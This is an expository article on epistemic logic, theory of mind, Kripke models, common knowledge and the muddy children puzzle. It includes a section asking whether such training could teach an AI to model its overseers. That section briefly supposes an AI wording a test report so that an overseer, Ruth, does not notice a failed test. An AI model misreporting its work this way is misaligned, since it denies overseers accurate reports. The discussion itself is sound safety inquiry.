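# Epistemic logic and common knowledge as a formal theory of mind

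## Epistemic logic, theory of mind and the question about AI training

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, including what people know about one another's knowledge. Philosophers developed its modern form in the 1950s and 1960s, and economists and computer scientists later took it up. Its subject overlaps with what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others and use these to explain or predict their behaviour.

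The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example that shows what epistemic logic is for. A waiter slips and spills gravy on a guest's white gown. She glares at him, and he says that he is sorry and that it was his fault. This tells her nothing new about the spill. He knows he was at fault, and her glare shows him that she knows it too. But he can't tell whether she knows that he knows, since she might think he blames the carpet. What each of them knows about the spill therefore doesn't explain why he apologizes. Explaining the apology takes three levels of knowledge, because the waiter wants to know that the guest knows that he knows he was at fault.

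### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" goes back to an article about chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who used it for the capacity to attribute mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to oneself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because the inferences yield predictions about what others will do. *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) quotes a later gloss in which Premack added explanation to prediction.

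Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to get at bananas, and after each one she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. She made all three errors on one problem, in which the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box before he could move it. Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed a purpose to the actor (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge of how to get them. They conceded that this experiment could not rule out two other explanations. Sarah might have completed a sequence familiar from her own life, or she might have picked what she herself would do in the actor's place.

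Another difficulty is that one can often predict what people will do by looking at the world and ignoring their minds. Bloom and German (2000) trace this point to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others. Suppose A knows the chocolate is in the basket and sees B hunting for food. A may expect B to try the basket simply because the chocolate is there. As long as B's belief is true, the belief and the facts give the same prediction, so a test of theory of mind needs somebody with a false belief.

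The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test in 1983 as a puppet play. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used the method to compare autistic children with two control groups, and their version became the standard one. Sally has a basket and Anne has a box. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. The child must say where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, but a child who answers according to where the marble actually is says the box.

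Young children consistently say the box, so they score lower than they would by guessing. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years. Some researchers credit infants with an understanding of false belief, but the findings conflict and most researchers remain unconvinced. Apes and monkeys understand what others want and whether others are ignorant of something, but it is still doubtful whether they understand false beliefs. Psychologists study beliefs about beliefs in older children. For example, *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* reports on children aged five to ten.

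A child might pass the test because she is good at keeping track of outdated information of any kind. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control for this that Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball, Anne then moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but a photograph has no mind. The control matters even more for machines, because a program with two variables, one for the marble's location and one for the last place Sally saw it, would pass the Sally–Anne task every time, and few people would credit it with a theory of mind.

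### Knowledge, belief and their orders

Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, but she does not know it, because the marble is not there. The main difference between knowledge and belief in epistemic logic is that only true things can be known, while a belief may be false. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write the condition on knowledge as *K<sub>i</sub>φ ⊃ φ*, which reads "if agent *i* knows *φ*, then *φ* is true".

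A true belief is not always knowledge, since it may be a lucky guess. The usual account of what else knowledge requires uses possible worlds, the complete ways things might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who hears well but cannot see her yard. The hen in the yard always clucks and the dog never barks. When Zoe hears clucking, her information leaves two possibilities open, a hen with a dog and a hen without one. Both include a hen, so she knows there is a hen, but only one includes a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog. Logicians record the possibilities open to every person in a single structure called a Kripke model.

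Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. If Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, Anne has a second-order belief. The order is the number of people in the chain, counting a person again each time they reappear, so the waiter's case is third-order although it involves only two people. The Sally–Anne task is first-order, since the child only has to work out what Sally thinks about a marble. People find deeper nesting difficult, and Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four levels. Epistemic logic allows well-formed formulas of any finite depth.

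The last two terms, mutual knowledge and common knowledge, apply to groups. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone in the group knows it. Suppose every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she may be the only one who knows. Then one of them tells the whole class. Now everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on without end, which makes the fact common knowledge. Since the students already knew about the instructor, they have learned only about each other's knowledge. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, mentions that an event also becomes common knowledge between two people if both are present when it happens and see each other there. Halpern and Moses give the handshake that seals an agreement as an everyday case.

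### Where the field came from

Medieval logicians wrote about the rules of knowledge and belief, and the English philosopher Ralph Strode published a general system of them in 1387. The modern field starts with Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 and with Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which interpreted knowledge in terms of possible worlds. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), to explain how people coordinate. The sociologist Morris Friedell had worked out a mathematical treatment slightly earlier. Aumann, an economist and mathematician, then defined common knowledge in terms of probability spaces. He used it to prove that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree", because their current estimates for an event must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge. In the 1980s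 computer scientists found that they needed the same ideas for networks of machines. Network designers habitually reasoned that a sender "knows" a packet has arrived once it gets the acknowledgement, and Halpern and Moses, in work first presented in 1984, defined exactly what "knows" means here. Halpern (1985), in *Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning About Knowledge*, invited researchers from the different fields to a meeting at Asilomar, California, and observed that mainly philosophers had done this research until then. The programme for March 1986, preserved in the index RankDBLP, lists Hintikka on knowledge in philosophy, Robert Moore on artificial intelligence and Aumann on economics. The Halpern and Moses paper won the 1997 Gödel Prize, an award for journal articles in theoretical computer science, and the citation in ACM SIGACT's *1997 Gödel Prize* (1997) credits it with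 a new and effective way of reasoning about distributed systems.

Logicians have since applied their tools to the psychologists' task. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) translates the Sally–Anne story into dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), the branch of epistemic logic that describes how events change knowledge and belief. The translation needs two yes-or-no facts, whether Sally is in the room and whether the marble is in the basket, and four events: Sally puts the marble in the basket, Sally leaves, Anne moves the marble unobserved, and Sally returns. The calculated result is that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) uses DEL to propose a general model of theory of mind, with the false-belief task as one instance.

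That model concentrates on belief and sets aside emotion and motivation. The restriction is easy to overlook because the Sally–Anne story is so simple. The calculation yields what Sally believes, but the child was asked where she will look. Answering that also requires assuming that she wants the marble and that people look for things where they believe those things are, and readers make these assumptions without noticing. A theory of mind in Premack and Woodruff's sense covers purposes as well as beliefs, while epistemic logic by itself represents only beliefs.

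### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it gives high probability to the words that come next. To answer a question, the program uses those probabilities to produce one word after another.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as worked answers in chemistry. It changes the same internal numbers as the original training did, so its effects can extend beyond the subject of the examples.

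In reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a second program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the correct ones. The method doesn't require anyone to write out solutions, and it suits any subject in which a computer can check the answers. That includes epistemic logic, because a computer can work out who knows what in a small puzzle by going through the possible worlds.

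Transfer occurs when training a model on one task improves its performance on another. For example, training in algebra might make a model better at physics. It is easy to mistake prior exposure for transfer, because the model may have seen the second task in its original training data. *MindGames* (2023) raises this concern about the standard theory-of-mind tests, which researchers have discussed so widely in print that the answers may be in that data.

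### The question about training

Some proposals for safer AI would limit a system's training data to mathematics and science, so that it learns as little as possible about its overseers, the people who check, correct or approve its work. Epistemic logic is an awkward case for these proposals. Anyone who sorted texts by discipline would keep it, since it is mathematics. Aumann's paper appeared in *The Annals of Statistics*, and the one by Halpern and Moses in the *Journal of the ACM*. But epistemic logic is about minds, or at least about knowers, and its literature is full of people guessing what other people think. This raises the question of whether a system that learned it might also learn to model its overseers.

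The worry has some merit. The formalism is general, so a rule that works for Sally works for an overseer who has missed an update. The puzzles also suit current training methods well. *MindGames* programmatically generates problems in dynamic epistemic logic and translates them into ordinary English, so a developer could produce training material in bulk without meaning to teach a model anything about people.

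Some evidence about how children learn supports the other side. Deaf children of hearing parents go through the same steps in developing theory of mind as other children, but they often reach milestones in adolescence that hearing children reach before school. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes this delay to the children being unable to hear their parents talk about other people and their inner states. If that is right, children learn much of their theory of mind from ordinary talk about minds, which a science-only training set would lack. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because a language model is not a child.

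Psychologists also disagree about what there is to learn. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews the main positions. Theory-theory holds that people understand each other through something like a scientific theory, whose hypotheses they test against experience. Simulation theory holds that they ask what they would do in the other person's place. A written formalism seems a better substitute for a theory than for a simulation, since a system trained on proofs and laboratory reports would have little of human life to simulate with. Cuzzolin considers a machine theory of mind useful for safety, because a machine that understands people can better predict them and explain what they do. So even if the answer to the question about AI training were yes, that would not show that the learning is harmful.

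"Modelling its overseers" covers at least four abilities, and the evidence for each is different. Suppose an overseer called Ruth approves an AI system's code changes after reading a test report.

Computing nested beliefs in a puzzle is the most formal of them. In the puzzle, Ruth believes whatever the report lists, and the report lists every test as passed. One test failed after she read it. Her colleague Tom saw her reading the report and has since heard about the failure. The task is to work out what Tom thinks Ruth believes. The puzzle gives all the information needed, and a program can mark the answer.

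Tracking the same beliefs in a story is harder in a different way, because the facts are spread across a week of messages and the reader isn't told who has read which ones. For example, the reader has to infer from a remark about a dentist's appointment that Ruth missed Tuesday's meeting.

What a real person will do, such as whether Ruth will approve the change, does not follow from the axioms of knowledge. Her decision depends partly on her belief that the tests passed, but also on her aims and habits, and she may overlook a consequence that a perfect reasoner would draw.

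Choosing actions that change what the person believes requires a prediction and also a comparison between things one might say or do. The system could word the report so that Ruth notices the failed test, or so that she doesn't. Both take the same ability, which people often use honestly, as the waiter did when he apologised.

Skill in one of these is weak evidence of skill in the next. A system could compute a tenth-order belief correctly and still miss that Ruth skims reports on Friday afternoons. Conversely, many good salespeople would fail the puzzle about Tom.

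## Building a model of who knows what

The puzzle about Ruth and Tom has a definite answer because we can list every way things might be and check them all. Logicians do this with a Kripke model, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. In a simple example, a coin lies heads up under a cup. Ann lifts the edge of the cup and looks at the coin. Bob, across the table, watches her but can't see the coin, and each notices that the other is paying attention.

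### The procedure

1. List the facts that matter. Here there is only one, that the coin lies heads up. Call it *h*.
2. List the possible worlds. One yes-or-no fact gives two worlds, heads and tails. In general, *n* such facts give up to 2<sup>n</sup> worlds, minus any combinations that can't occur.
3. For each person, link the worlds that this person cannot tell apart. Ann has seen the coin, so she has no link between heads and tails. Bob has one, running in both directions. Both people also have a link from each world to itself, since nobody can tell a world apart from itself.
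4. Mark the actual world, which is heads.
5. Read off what each person knows. A person knows whatever is true in every world that their links lead to from the actual one.

Ann's only link from the heads world leads back to the heads world, where *h* is true, so she knows that the coin is heads. Bob's links lead to both worlds, so he doesn't know whether it is heads or tails.

To find out what Bob knows about Ann, one applies the same rule twice, first to Ann and then to Bob. In the heads world, Ann knows the coin is heads. In the tails world, her only link leads back to tails, so she knows it is tails. In both worlds, then, she knows which side is up. Bob's links lead only to these two worlds, so he knows that Ann knows which side is up. He does not know that Ann knows it is heads, because in the tails world she doesn't.

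Formally, a Kripke model consists of a non-empty set *W* of worlds, a set of links *R<sub>i</sub>* for each person *i*, and a valuation *V*, which fixes the facts that are true at each world. Links have a direction: *w R<sub>a</sub> v* means that if Ann were in world *w*, she could not rule out world *v*. The valuation settles plain facts such as *h*, and "not" and "and" work as they do in ordinary logic. The condition for knowledge is this:

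*K<sub>a</sub>φ* is true at *w* if and only if *φ* is true at every world *v* such that *w R<sub>a</sub> v*.

The formula *φ* may contain a *K*, so this condition covers nested knowledge of any order. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", *K<sub>b</sub>(K<sub>a</sub>h ∨ K<sub>a</sub>¬h)* means that Bob knows that Ann knows whether *h* is true.

*A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter from the textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, gives a general rule: two worlds are linked for a person when she has the same information in both. A poker player's information is her own hand, for example, so she has links among all the deals that give her that hand. These links sort the worlds into separate groups, and each world is linked to itself and to every other world in its group. Mathematicians call such a set of links an equivalence relation, and economists call the set of groups an information partition.

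### Knowledge or belief

Before drawing the links, a modeller has to decide whether they stand for knowledge or belief. Knowledge links always include one from the actual world to itself, because people can only know what is true, but belief links need not. Suppose the coin is heads up, but Bob glimpses its reflection in a spoon and mistakes it for tails. His only belief link from the heads world now leads to the tails world. By the same truth condition as before, with *B* in place of *K*, Bob believes that the coin is tails up.

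*A Model for Knowledge* gives the example of Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry takes drugs. Harry is therefore drug-free in every world that Fred considers possible. Fred may say he knows Harry is drug-free, but if Harry does take drugs, Fred only believes it.

A model represents knowledge for stories in which people have incomplete but accurate information, such as the original coin story, and belief for stories in which someone is mistaken, such as the Sally–Anne task. It can also represent both, with two sets of links for each person.

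Logicians state the difference between the two as a choice of axioms, which are principles that hold whatever the particular facts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matches each axiom with a property of the links:

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Property of the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | *K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)* | Anyone who knows *φ*, and knows that *φ* implies *ψ*, knows *ψ* | None: it holds in every Kripke model |
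| T | *Kφ → φ* | What people know is true | Reflexive: every world links to itself |
| D | *Kφ → ¬K¬φ* | Nobody knows both *φ* and its opposite | Serial: every world links to at least one world |
| 4 | *Kφ → KKφ* | People who know something know that they know it | Transitive: if *w* links to *v* and *v* links to *u*, then *w* links to *u* |
| 5 | *¬Kφ → K¬Kφ* | People who don't know something know that they don't | Euclidean: if *w* links to both *v* and *u*, then *v* links to *u* |

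Given a set of worlds and links, an axiom holds for every way of distributing facts over the worlds if and only if the links have the matching property. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives a short proof for axiom 4 in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*. Suppose the links are transitive and Ann knows *φ* at *w*. Take any world *v* that she cannot rule out at *w*, and any world *u* that she could not rule out at *v*. By transitivity *w* links to *u*, so *φ* is true at *u*. She would therefore know *φ* at *v* too, and since *v* could be any world that *w* links to, she knows at *w* that she knows *φ*. Now suppose that *w* links to *v* and *v* links to *u*, but *w* does not link to *u*. Let *φ* be true at exactly the worlds that *w* links to. Then Ann knows *φ* at *w* but not at *v*, because *φ* is false at *u*. So at *w* she doesn't know that she knows *φ*.

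Axioms K, T and 5 make up the system S5, whose links are equivalence relations. Axiom 4 follows from these. If *w* links to itself and to *v*, the Euclidean property makes *v* link back to *w*, and once all links run both ways, the same property makes them transitive. T is too strong for belief. Replacing it with D, and adding 4 because it no longer follows from the other axioms, gives the system KD45. People in a KD45 model can be wrong, but they never contradict themselves and they always have correct beliefs about what they believe. Bob with his spoon fits this description, while the coin model without the spoon is an S5 model. Fagin and his co-authors, like many others, use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief.

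A modeller can drop any axiom except K by redrawing the links. K contributes to logical omniscience, the idealisation that people know every consequence of what they know.

### Do people know what they don't know?

In the coin model, Bob satisfies axiom 5 because he knows that he doesn't know which side is up. But according to the lecture notes *5 Epistemic Logic*, philosophers almost universally reject the axiom as a general principle, usually because people can have false beliefs. Sally, for example, wrongly thinks she knows that the marble is in the basket, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.

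A formal version of this argument combines axiom 5 with three principles that look harmless: people believe what they know, their beliefs are consistent, and when they believe something they believe that they know it. Suppose Sally believes *φ*. Then she believes that she knows *φ*. Since her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe that she doesn't know *φ*, and so she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. But by axiom 5, if she didn't know *φ*, she would know that she didn't. So she does know *φ*. The same argument works for any belief, so every belief would be knowledge and nobody could believe anything false.

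The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that giving up any one of the four assumptions blocks the result. A defender of axiom 5 could therefore keep it and deny that believing something means believing that one knows it. This denial is plausible for tentative beliefs, such as a hunch about the weather, but it doesn't help with Sally, who has no doubts about where her marble is.

Axiom 5 can also fail when nobody believes anything false. *A Model for Knowledge* gives another example with Fred, whose wife Harriet told him that she was visiting her friend Alice. He has forgotten, and for all he can tell, she said she was visiting her brother. But if she had said that, he would have remembered, because she and her brother had just had a fight. Fred's links therefore lead from the actual world to the world where she said she was visiting her brother, but not back. He doesn't know that Harriet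 said she was visiting her brother, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, though he might realize this if he thought for a minute.

The best case for the axiom comes from machines. A program might store a finite list of statements, all received through a reliable channel, and count as knowing whatever follows from them. It can search the list to find out whether a given statement is there. No false statement gets onto the list, so the problem about Sally cannot arise. Computer scientists often have systems like this in mind when they assume S5.

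Some logicians prefer a compromise in which the axiom applies only to truths: if *φ* is true and a person doesn't know it, they know that they don't. Adding this to K, T and 4 gives a system called S4.4. It handles Sally's case, since her belief is false, but it has trouble with lucky true beliefs. Suppose someone driving through a valley full of fake barns happens to look at the only real one. He correctly believes it is a barn, and many philosophers would say he doesn't know it, but he thinks he does.

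### Do people know what they know?

Axiom 4, also called the KK principle, is more controversial. Hintikka defended it in *Knowledge and Belief* and clarified the defence in 1970. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs it, his argument concerns a strong concept of knowledge, on which people know something only if their evidence is conclusive, meaning that no further inquiry could give them a reason to stop believing it. Suppose someone's evidence for *φ* leaves open the possibility that they don't know *φ*. Further inquiry might then reveal that they don't, which would be a reason to stop believing *φ*, so their evidence isn't conclusive. Conclusive evidence must therefore rule out not knowing, and anyone who has it can know that they know.

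This argument protects the axiom from some obvious objections. For example, small children and animals know things without having any concept of knowledge, but Hintikka could answer that they know them only in the everyday sense. But very little of what people ordinarily call knowledge would meet the stronger standard. Hintikka had doubts about the strong concept, partly because evidence that makes further inquiry pointless also ends discussion.

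Williamson's objection starts from the limits of eyesight. Suppose someone looks from a distance at an unmarked clock face with one hand, and can distinguish two positions only if they are more than five minutes apart. If the hand points straight up, the observer knows that it is within five minutes of the top. But they can't rule out that it is at four minutes past, and if it were there, they couldn't rule out eight minutes past. So for all they know, they don't know that the hand is within five minutes of the top. The links lead from zero to four and from four to eight, but not from zero to eight, so they are not transitive.

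The same idea gives an argument that doesn't need a model. A tree in the distance is 600 inches tall, and an observer's eyesight is so imprecise that if they know the tree isn't *n* inches tall, it isn't *n* + 1 inches tall either. They know that it isn't one inch tall. By axiom 4 they know that they know this, so if they know how imprecise their eyesight is, they can work out that it isn't two inches tall. Repeating this reasoning leads to the conclusion that they know the tree isn't 600 inches tall, which is impossible because it is. At least one of the assumptions must be false, and Williamson thinks it is axiom 4.

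Defenders of the axiom have several replies. Williamson supports some of his arguments with a safety condition, which says that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Neta and Rohrbaugh offer a counterexample. A woman drinks a glass of pure water. The person next to her has just won the lottery, but would have slipped a tasteless poison into the glass after losing. The drinker seems to know that her water is pure, although she could easily have been wrong. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an argument from inexact knowledge, like the one about the tree, can be made without the premise that the safety condition supports. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) challenges Williamson's key premise directly, arguing that it is ambiguous and that the argument fails once the premise is stated properly.

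Another defence ties knowledge to normal conditions. On this view, looking at the clock puts the observer into a state that, when conditions are normal, occurs only if the hand is in a certain region. If conditions are normal, the observer knows that the hand is there. Defenders argue that the state indicates the region in every possible world if it does in any, so it also indicates that the observer knows. Williamson objects that what counts as normal varies between worlds. When it had only recently become normal for women to vote, it was not yet normal for this to be normal. He also objects that the view makes observers implausibly well informed about their own states, since someone with an exact image of the clock in their brain would still have to read it.

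Daniel Greco, who shares this view, adds in *Could KK Be OK?* (2014) that the standards for knowledge change with context. He argues that axiom 4 holds as long as the context stays fixed, and only seems to fail because people shift between contexts.

Little of this matters for the coin, since heads and tails look so different that Ann doesn't have to estimate anything. A modeller should be more careful with axiom 4 when people have to judge a matter of degree, for example when Ann has to tell from Bob's voice how annoyed he is.

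### What a group knows

The operators for groups build on individual knowledge. *E<sub>G</sub>φ* stands for mutual knowledge of *φ* in the group *G*. For Ann and Bob, it is short for *K<sub>a</sub>φ ∧ K<sub>b</sub>φ*, where ∧ means "and". Applying *E* twice gives *E<sub>G</sub>E<sub>G</sub>φ*, or *E²φ*, which means that everyone knows that everyone knows *φ*. Common knowledge, *C<sub>G</sub>φ*, requires *E<sup>k</sup>φ* for every *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. No formula of finite length built from the *K* operators can express this, so common knowledge needs its own operator.

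One can still check common knowledge without going through an infinite list. *Eφ* is true at a world if *φ* is true in every world that one link leads to, whoever the link belongs to. *E²φ* is true if *φ* is true in every world that two links in a row lead to, even if the links belong to different people, and *E<sup>k</sup>φ* is true if the same holds for chains of *k* links. So *φ* is common knowledge at a world if and only if it is true in every world that any chain of links leads to, however long the chain and whoever the links belong to.

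In the coin model, chains from the heads world lead only to the heads and tails worlds. Ann knows which side is up in both worlds, so it is common knowledge that she knows. Bob doesn't know in either, so his ignorance is common knowledge too. The fact *h* isn't even mutual knowledge, because Bob doesn't know it.

Logicians also define distributed knowledge, which is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. A world is possible for the group only if no member can rule it out. Suppose two players each hold one of three cards and the third lies face down. Neither player knows what the face-down card is, but its identity is distributed knowledge between them.

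### Where models go wrong

An error in a model often shows up as knowledge that somebody shouldn't have. The tails world has to stay in the model because Bob considers it possible, even though the coin is heads up and Ann knows it. If it were deleted, Bob's only remaining link would lead to heads, so he would know the side without having looked, and it would even be common knowledge that the coin is heads up. In the card game, when a player holds A, the model must even keep a deal in which he holds B, though both players may be able to rule that deal out. This is because he thinks his opponent may hold C, and an opponent holding C would think that he might hold B.

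A model may also need more than one world in which the coin is heads up, because what people know can differ between them. Suppose Ann leaves the room and Bob may or may not have peeked at the coin while she was away. There is then one heads world in which he peeked and another in which he didn't, and only the second has a link for Bob to a tails world. If he did peek, then Ann and Bob both know that the coin is heads up, but Ann doesn't know that Bob knows. A model with a single heads world cannot represent this.

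Missing links have a similar effect. *A Model for Knowledge* describes a group of children who may have mud on their foreheads. Each can see everyone's forehead except their own, so the only worlds a child can't tell apart are those identical except for whether that child is muddy. If everybody knows that one child is blind, he needs many more links between worlds. If the modeller leaves them out, the blind child in the model will know exactly which of his friends are muddy.

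The hardest errors to notice come from facts left off the list. Anything that holds in every world of a model is common knowledge in that model, including whatever the modeller took for granted. The coin model has no entry for whether Ann looked or whether Bob was watching, so both are common knowledge. The story justified that, since each of them noticed the other paying attention. In a variant where Bob watches Ann look but she never finds out whether he was watching, three yes-or-no facts matter (heads, looked, watching), which makes eight worlds. One of Ann's links leads from the actual world to a world in which Bob wasn't watching. From there, one of Bob's links leads to a world in which Ann never looked and doesn't know which side is up. It is therefore not common knowledge that Ann knows the side, although both of them know that she does.

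A good way to test a model is to write down statements that the story makes true and check whether they are true in the model. Here the statements must be at least third-order to distinguish the two-world model from the eight-world model, because every first-order and second-order statement about the coin has the same truth value in both. The models first differ on whether Ann knows that Bob knows that she knows which side is up.

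## Updating the model when something is said or seen

A Kripke model describes a single moment. Once Ann tells Bob that the coin is heads up, the old model is wrong, because in it Bob still considers tails possible. Dynamic epistemic logic has rules that compute the new model from the old one and a description of what happened. Without such rules, a modeller would have to work out by hand what everybody learned from each remark, which is usually what the model is meant to show.

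### Public announcements

The simplest case is a true statement that everyone hears and accepts, when all of this is common knowledge. In *Logics of public communications*, Plaza (1989) handled this case by deleting every world where the statement is false and keeping the remaining worlds and the links between them. If Ann announces that the coin is heads up, we delete the tails world. Bob's only remaining link leads to the heads world, so he now knows that the coin is heads up. No chain of links leads to any other world, so that fact is also common knowledge.

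The formula *[φ!]ψ* means that *ψ* is true after a public announcement of *φ*. It is true at a world *w* if and only if *φ* is false at *w*, or *ψ* is true at *w* in the model that contains only the *φ*-worlds. The first condition is a convention for cases where *φ* is false and so can't be truthfully announced.

The update also depends on who is speaking. When Ann says that the coin is heads up, her listeners learn that she knows it, so strictly speaking, the update deletes the worlds where *K<sub>a</sub>h* is false. In the coin model, these are just the worlds where *h* is false, but when the speaker might have been unsure, they can also include worlds where *h* is true and she doesn't know it.

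One can also work out the effect of an announcement without changing the model, by using equivalences such as this one:

*[φ!]K<sub>b</sub>ψ ↔ (φ → K<sub>b</sub>[φ!]ψ)*

Suppose *φ* is true and is announced. Bob will then know *ψ* if and only if he already knows that *ψ* would be true after the announcement. Using such equivalences repeatedly translates any statement about what is true after an announcement into a longer statement about what is true before it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), this translation is no longer possible in general once the language includes common knowledge.

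### The muddy children

The standard example is a puzzle about three children who have been playing outside. Amy and Ben have mud on their foreheads, and Cath does not. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then repeatedly asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward. The children reason perfectly, and this is common knowledge. Nobody moves at the first request, Amy and Ben step forward at the second, and Cath steps forward at the third.

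Three yes-or-no facts give eight worlds. Three letters name each world, *m* for muddy and *c* for clean, in the order Amy, Ben, Cath. The actual world is *mmc*. A child's links connect worlds that differ only in whether that child's forehead is muddy. For example, Amy can't tell *mmc* from *cmc*.

| What happens | Worlds deleted | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 8 |
| The father makes his statement | *ccc* | 7 |
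| Nobody steps forward at the first request | *mcc, cmc, ccm* | 4 |
| Only Amy and Ben step forward at the second request | *mcm, cmm, mmm* | 1 |

In *mcc*, Amy would have seen two clean faces, concluded that she was the muddy child, and stepped forward at once. The same goes for Ben in *cmc* and Cath in *ccm*. When nobody moves, everyone can delete these three worlds. Amy's link from *mmc* to *cmc* disappears, so she knows that she is muddy, and Ben likewise knows that he is. Cath still can't tell *mmc* from *mmm*. When Amy and Ben step forward at the second request, only *mmc* is left, because nobody would have stepped forward in *mmm*, and a different pair would have in *mcm* and *cmm*. Cath then knows that she is clean.

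However many children there are, if *k* of them are muddy, the muddy ones first know they are muddy at request *k*. The proof shows by induction on *j* that after *j* requests at which nobody has moved, the worlds left are exactly those with at least *j* + 1 muddy children.

- For *j* = 0, this is what the father's statement achieves.
- Suppose the claim holds for *j*, and consider the next request. In a world with exactly *j* + 1 muddy children, each of them sees *j* muddy faces. The world in which she herself is clean has only *j* muddy children and is gone, so she knows she is muddy and steps forward. In a world with more muddy children than that, changing any one child's forehead still leaves at least *j* + 1 muddy, so the alternative world is still there and nobody knows. If nobody moves, the worlds with exactly *j* + 1 muddy children go, and those with at least *j* + 2 remain.

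With *k* muddy children, nobody steps forward at the first *k* − 1 requests, and all the muddy children step forward at request *k*. A clean child sees *k* muddy faces and can't yet rule out being muddy child number *k* + 1, so the clean children have to wait for one more request.

In Plaza's version the children speak in turn. After the father's statement, the first child says that she doesn't know whether she is muddy, which deletes *mcc*. The second says the same, which deletes *cmc* and *mmc*. In all four remaining worlds, the third child is muddy and knows it. Plaza also used a computer to apply this method to a harder puzzle about two whole numbers greater than 1. Mr. Sum has heard only their sum and Mr. Product only their product. Mr. Product says that he doesn't know the numbers, and Mr. Sum replies that he already knew that. Mr. Product then works them out, and so does Mr. Sum after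 him. Among pairs of numbers up to 100, the program found four that fit: 4 and 13, 4 and 61, 16 and 73, and 64 and 73.

Nobody knows who invented the muddy children puzzle. The logician Hans van Ditmarsch (2026), in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, found the oldest trace in a footnote to an 1823 edition of Rabelais. It describes a parlour game in which people pinch their neighbours' noses or chins and try not to laugh. Two players have secretly blackened their fingers with burnt cork, and the people they smear laugh all the more, each thinking the joke is on the other. Van Ditmarsch found nothing similar between the 1830s and the 1930s. In Japan the puzzle is called Dirac's Riddle, apparently because the physicist Paul Dirac told it on a visit in 1929. Maurice Kraitchik published a version with three philosophers in 1942, and the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published one with three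 ladies laughing in a railway carriage in 1953. In both versions, one person works out that their own face must be dirty, and it is unclear why the other two, who have the same evidence, don't do so at the same moment. The father's repeated requests in the muddy children puzzle remove this problem by fixing when everybody acts.

### Why the father's statement matters

The father seems to be telling the children something they already know, since Amy can see that Ben is muddy, Ben can see that Amy is, and Cath can see both. But without his statement, nobody would ever step forward. In the model with all eight worlds, every child in every world has a link to a world where their own forehead is different, so no child in any world knows whether their own forehead is muddy. When nobody steps forward, there are therefore no worlds to delete, and the model stays the same however many times the father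 asks.

The children lacked knowledge about what the others knew. Amy can't rule out *cmc*, and in that world Ben would see two clean faces and couldn't rule out *ccc*. So Amy doesn't know that Ben knows that somebody is muddy. More generally, if *k* children are muddy, the shortest chain to the world without mud has *k* links, because each link can turn only one muddy child clean. "At least one child is muddy" is therefore true with *k* − 1 levels of "everyone knows" in front of it, but not with *k*. With forty muddy children, it is true with thirty-nine levels, which is still short of common knowledge. The father's statement deletes the world without mud and makes the fact common knowledge.

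Another version of the puzzle, which van Ditmarsch adapts from a story by Moses, Dolev and Halpern, shows that the children need to get the information publicly. The father announces only that he will give each child a private envelope with information about the mud, without saying when. All three children get theirs before the first request. If Amy is the only muddy child, she steps forward. But if Amy and Ben are both muddy, nobody ever does. When Ben doesn't move at the first request, Amy can't tell whether he saw mud on her or hadn't received his envelope.

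A child's action is informative only if the child would have acted differently in another possible world. In a further variant, Amy and Ben are muddy, and after making his statement the father empties a bucket of water over Amy. At the first request she steps forward, because she knows she is now clean. Everybody expected her to do so whatever she had seen on the others' faces, so Ben learns nothing from it and never finds out that he is muddy.

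### True statements that become false

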